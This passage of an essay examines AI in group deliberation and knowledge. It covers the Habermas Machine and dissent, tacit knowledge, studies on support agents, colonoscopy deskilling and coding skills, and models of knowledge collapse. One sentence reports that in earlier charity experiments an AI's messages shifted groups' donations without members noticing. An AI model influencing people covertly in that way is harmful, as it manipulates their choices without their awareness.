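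Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". People outside the groups also rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which is evidence against the idea that members preferred them for being vague. But these raters found no difference in how well the two included the minority's view. A more direct test would be to ask each member, after they endorse a statement, what the group should now do. If their answers differed as much as before, the statement would have hidden the conflict.

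*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, but left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and views on Brexit didn't move. These results don't show whether the assembly's judgment improved.

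The follow-up paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simulated election makes fairness adjustable, since organisers can amplify a minority by changing how it counts votes. In the voting-age example, counting the two opponents' ballots double would make "Keep it at 18" beat both rivals by four votes to three. The choice of rule is therefore a political decision, and members should know about it beforehand. The paper also concedes that language models are opaque and unpredictable, which is hard to reconcile with democratic standards of transparency. This is a practical worry, because in the charity experiments described earlier the AI's messages shifted groups' donations without members being able to tell.

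### Keeping disagreement on the record

The designs that protect dissent add something to the discussion while letting people speak for themselves. Examples are the AI that raised its own objections alongside the junior and the message suggestions that considered other people's views. AI weakens dissent when it speaks in a person's place, as the private relay did, or when it gives everyone a confident answer before they have said what they think. A unanimous panel of AIs is especially risky, and showing people the strongest case against the panel's answer would probably be an easy improvement.

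The Habermas Machine gives every member a private chance to object, which a shy person may prefer to a meeting, and it uses the objections. But it then returns a single text that doesn't show who still disagrees or why. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two alternatives. Pol.is, an online platform, lets people vote on each other's statements and maps the groups of opinion that emerge. Other researchers have worked out how to choose several statements that together represent the range of opinions in proportion. A simpler remedy would be to let the minority attach its own statement, as dissenting judges do.

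Groups that already agree have to produce dissent some other way. Nemeth described to Schlitz an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that decides which shares to buy and then has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong. The writer must also answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to sincere dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter, because the writer starts to see the weaknesses of the decision. An AI could draft the memo in a minute and might well find more weaknesses, but nobody at the firm would then have spent days trying to believe that the purchase was a mistake.

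## What happens to knowledge that cannot be written down?

Whoever writes Finchwood's memo has to put every doubt into words. But an experienced investor may feel uneasy about a company without being able to say why, and the unease may be justified. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Groups use a great deal of tacit knowledge. An AI that works from text might miss it, or might learn it and share it with others. People who rely on the AI might also stop acquiring it themselves.

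### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

The bicycle that Frické uses to illustrate know-how was one of Polanyi's examples. Physicists can state a rule for staying upright. For a given lean, the rider must steer into a curve whose tightness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone ride. Polanyi thought skilled people rely on many things without attending to them. A carpenter feels the hammer in the palm but attends to the nail, and a pianist who starts thinking about individual fingers may have to stop playing.

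The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something can't consist entirely of knowing facts or rules. Suppose a doctor had to consult a rule before every intelligent act. Choosing the right rule for a patient is also an intelligent act, because the doctor can do it well or badly, so the doctor would need another rule for making that choice, and so on without end. Doctors can treat patients, so at some point they must be relying on skill rather than a rule.

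These arguments don't show that all unwritten knowledge is impossible to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that none succeeded using published papers alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge.

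| Collins's term | Why nobody has written it down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Social reasons, such as secrecy, or not realising that others don't know it | A laser builder doesn't think to mention that one wire must be short |
| Somatic | The body can do it, but people can't do it by following instructions | Balancing on a bicycle |
| Collective | A community holds it, and it changes as the community does | Cycling in the traffic of a particular city |

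An AI could draw out much relational knowledge just by asking good questions. Machines can also acquire some bodily skills, and Collins accepted that a robot can ride a bicycle. He thought the real barrier was collective knowledge, because people learn it by living in a society and machines don't. Large language models are a harder case for his argument than the machines he had in mind in 2010, since they learn from so much of what communities have written. They have presumably learned a good deal about how cyclists behave in Amsterdam, but less about what a particular committee means when it calls a candidate "solid".

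Some knowledge is hard to collect because it is scattered. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. The shipper could easily put this into words, but a planner wouldn't know to ask, and by the time it appeared in a statistical report the ship would have left. Hayek's solution was the price system, which lets people act on what others know without having to be told. A committee has no prices, so it depends on members speaking up. An assistant that follows every channel in a company could collect some of this knowledge, but only if somebody types it.

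### Can people turn skill into documents?

Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) that firms innovate by converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and back. Their best-known case is a bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita developed in the 1980s. Its early loaves were poor, so a software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel. Tanaka noticed that the baker twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and described this to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". They put ribs inside the machine to imitate the motion, and the bread improved.

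The organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas objected in 2003 that Nonaka and Takeuchi had misread Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as knowledge that no one had written down yet. Polanyi thought that all explicit knowledge depends on a tacit part. Tsoukas held that people can't capture or convert tacit knowledge, and that it shows only in what they do. On this view, Tanaka produced a new and useful description of the baker's work but did not put the baker's skill into words, so someone who read "twisting stretch" still couldn't make the hotel's bread.

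Tsoukas seems right about what happened, but Matsushita only needed a machine that made decent bread from standard ingredients, not the baker's whole skill. A group has more to lose if it treats a written procedure as a replacement for the person who wrote it, because the procedure won't cover unusual conditions such as damp flour.

### Learning from what experts do

Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, describe how programmers in the 1980s built "expert systems" from hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts. The systems helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but had limited commercial success. This is consistent with Polanyi's argument that people know more than they can tell, since interviews collect only what experts can tell.

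Later AI systems learned from examples of what people did, which weakens Tsoukas's objection as it applies to AI. If tacit knowledge shows only in action, a system that learns from records of action has access to it without anyone having to put it into words.

The best evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats with customers. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average.

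Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The most skilled and experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) reported a productivity gain of 34% for novice and low-skilled agents, compared with an average of 14%. They suggest the AI learned the habits of the best agents and passed them on to the others.

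The company's AI assistant sometimes failed without warning, which provided a natural test of whether agents had learned anything from it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant still solved problems faster than they did before they had it, so they had learned some of the skill themselves. Agents who followed its suggestions more closely also gained more.

This was a favourable case for AI. The work consisted entirely of text, the company had millions of past conversations, and it could tell whether the agent had solved the problem. A hiring committee's best judge of character leaves no such record. The small decline among the best agents also matters, because the AI presumably learned what a good conversation looks like from theirs. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer service field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, similarly suggests that AI can disrupt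 how top performers work. If they start to follow suggestions based on their own earlier habits, the next version of the assistant will have fewer new habits to learn from.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The opposite worry is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they leave the work to a machine. The most widely reported evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

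Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without AI in the three months after. The 1,443 colonoscopies were done by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 before. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

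A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm rather than adenomas, so the two countries' percentages aren't directly comparable.

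| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found something | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle figure for Poland is odd because doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same doctors had without it a few months earlier, whereas AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points across 20 randomised trials. So something besides deskilling may have lowered detection in those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and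 sex, among other things, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it for comparison had already become less skilled by using it on other days. Both explanations could be partly true.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses, but a habit is presumably easier to restore than a skill.

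For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp once they no longer had the AI were somewhere between 0.76 and 1.12 times what they had been before. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a fall that large looks unlikely in this group. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, the two studies make it reasonable to suspect deskilling in colonoscopy, but they don't establish it.

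### Skills that people never acquire

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks that required a programming library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

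The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. People also need to be able to find errors to check an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

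| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions and ended by having it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
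| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Nobody assigned the developers to these styles, and the groups are tiny, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. But the pattern suggests one reason support agents learned from their AI and many of these developers didn't. The support agents still had to conduct each conversation, and over months they saw thousands of good replies in context. The developers who did worst had handed over the part of the task that would have taught them something. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with coding agents, which do more of the work unasked.

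People also learn tacit knowledge by working next to someone who has it, as Tanaka did with the baker. In a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, each firm saves money by automating entry-level tasks, but beginners no longer work alongside experts, so less tacit knowledge passes to the next generation and the economy grows more slowly in the long run.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, extend this worry from firms to whole communities. They built a mathematical model in which a good decision needs both general knowledge, which anyone can use, and knowledge of the person's own situation. An apple grower, for example, needs to know how frost kills blossom and how cold it gets in the bottom row of the orchard. When people study their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. The AI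 in the model gives each person good advice about their own situation but adds nothing to general knowledge.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose growers save their harvest only if they are right about both frost in general and their own trees. They can learn about their trees by walking the orchard at night, but they would give up a tenth of a harvest to avoid the lost sleep. Without AI, walking raises their chance of being right about their own trees from 50% to 90%. With AI, walking raises it only from 85% to 95%.

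| | Right about frost in general | Right about own trees | Average result, in harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, everybody walks | 80% | 90% | 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62 |
| AI arrives, nobody walks | 80% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Some years later | 60% | 85% | 0.51 |

When the AI arrives, walking at night would add only 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 of a harvest, too little to justify the effort. So every grower sensibly stops walking and is better off at first. But the walks were also how growers noticed that new varieties froze at different temperatures. As that knowledge goes out of date, growers end up worse off than before they had the AI. They still have no reason to walk, because the gain has fallen to 0.06 of a harvest and one person's walks would hardly change what the community knows.

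Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance (the average squared error of the community's best estimate). Suppose the variance is 0.25, so the precision is 4. A year of learning raises the precision to 5, which cuts the variance to 0.20. Changes in the world then add 0.05, returning the variance to 0.25. If people stop learning, the variance rises by 0.05 a year without limit.

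In the model, whether a community's knowledge can recover depends on how strongly people cut back on learning when the reward for it falls. Suppose the precision of that knowledge is already low and falls to a quarter of its level. The reward for learning then halves, while the effort needed to stop any further decline falls to a sixteenth. If people reduce their effort by 2% for each 1% fall in the reward, their effort falls to a quarter, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If they reduce it by 6% for each 1%, it falls to a sixty-fourth, and knowledge shrinks towards nothing. The threshold between these two outcomes is a 4% reduction in effort for each 1% fall in the reward.

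### Which assumptions carry the result?

A response above 4% is strong, since a 10% lower reward would have to make people cut their learning by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this response. Only the trap depends on the response being that strong. With a weaker one, the model still predicts that general knowledge falls as the AI improves, and that beyond some level of accuracy a better AI leaves people worse off.

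The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge matters more. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in two extensions. If AI produces some general knowledge itself, the community ends up with a low level of it instead of none, but more accurate personal advice still reduces that level. If AI also helps pool what people learn, the harm remains unless pooling improves fast enough. They accept that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. So the model fits best where checking is slow, such as when growers must wait ten years to see whether a new way of pruning works. Even there, an AI that read every grower's records might learn more from them than the growers did.

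Other assumptions look weak for small groups. In the model, each person is one of a vast number, so nobody gains from what they personally add. In a cooperative of twelve growers, each member's walks make a difference, and the twelve can agree to take turns. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people pass on what they know. This is a fair criticism, and elders would slow the decline. But elders must first have learned what they pass on, and Ide's model concerns what happens if their successors don't learn it.

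There is only partial evidence that this is already happening. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The fall fits the model's first step, because people who ask an AI no longer leave an answer for others to find, but it doesn't show that programmers know less.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent collapse by deliberately making the AI's personal advice less accurate. If knowledge had already fallen too far, a temporary ban would have to come first. The critique calls this politically infeasible, which seems right. The two papers agree on an alternative, which is to get better at sharing and pooling what people learn. In the model, this helps however good the AI is.

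The phrase "knowledge collapse" also appeared in the news in autumn 2026 with a different meaning. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) described tests of 27 language models on 155 topics. Every model gave less varied information than a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, was at least 18.7% less varied. The tests measured the information AI passes on, not what people know. The underlying paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), also found that models' answers were generally becoming more varied.

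Narrow sources matter for the kind of knowledge Hayek described. Using a separate model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that replacing several AI systems, each trained on local data or one topic, with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. A cooperative might therefore do better with an assistant that learns from its own orchards than with one that gives every grower in the world the same advice.

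### The member who would have noticed

In the hospital example, the patient's fast breathing was not on the chart until the nurse counted it. Perhaps the nurse counted because something about the patient looked wrong in a way the nurse could not have described.

If the nurse no longer notices such things, the team gets no answer from that person rather than a wrong one, and nobody knows that anything is missing. An AI that reads the chart can't mention the breathing. A facilitator that asks quiet members to speak can't draw out the observation either, because nobody made it. In a hidden profile, the members at least hold the missing information between them. The loss may also affect the kind of knowledge Collins calls collective, since colleagues learn what to look out for partly by watching one another.

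The group also loses its check on the AI. In the earlier example, the hybrid confirmation tree was slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. If years of relying on AI reduced the doctors' own accuracy from 70% to 60%, the tree would be right only 74.4% of the time, and the hospital would do better to follow the AI alone.

The hospital might not notice this for a long time, because its everyday results would include the AI's help. The Polish clinics could see that doctors' unaided detection had fallen only because they switched the AI off on some days and recorded what the doctors found.
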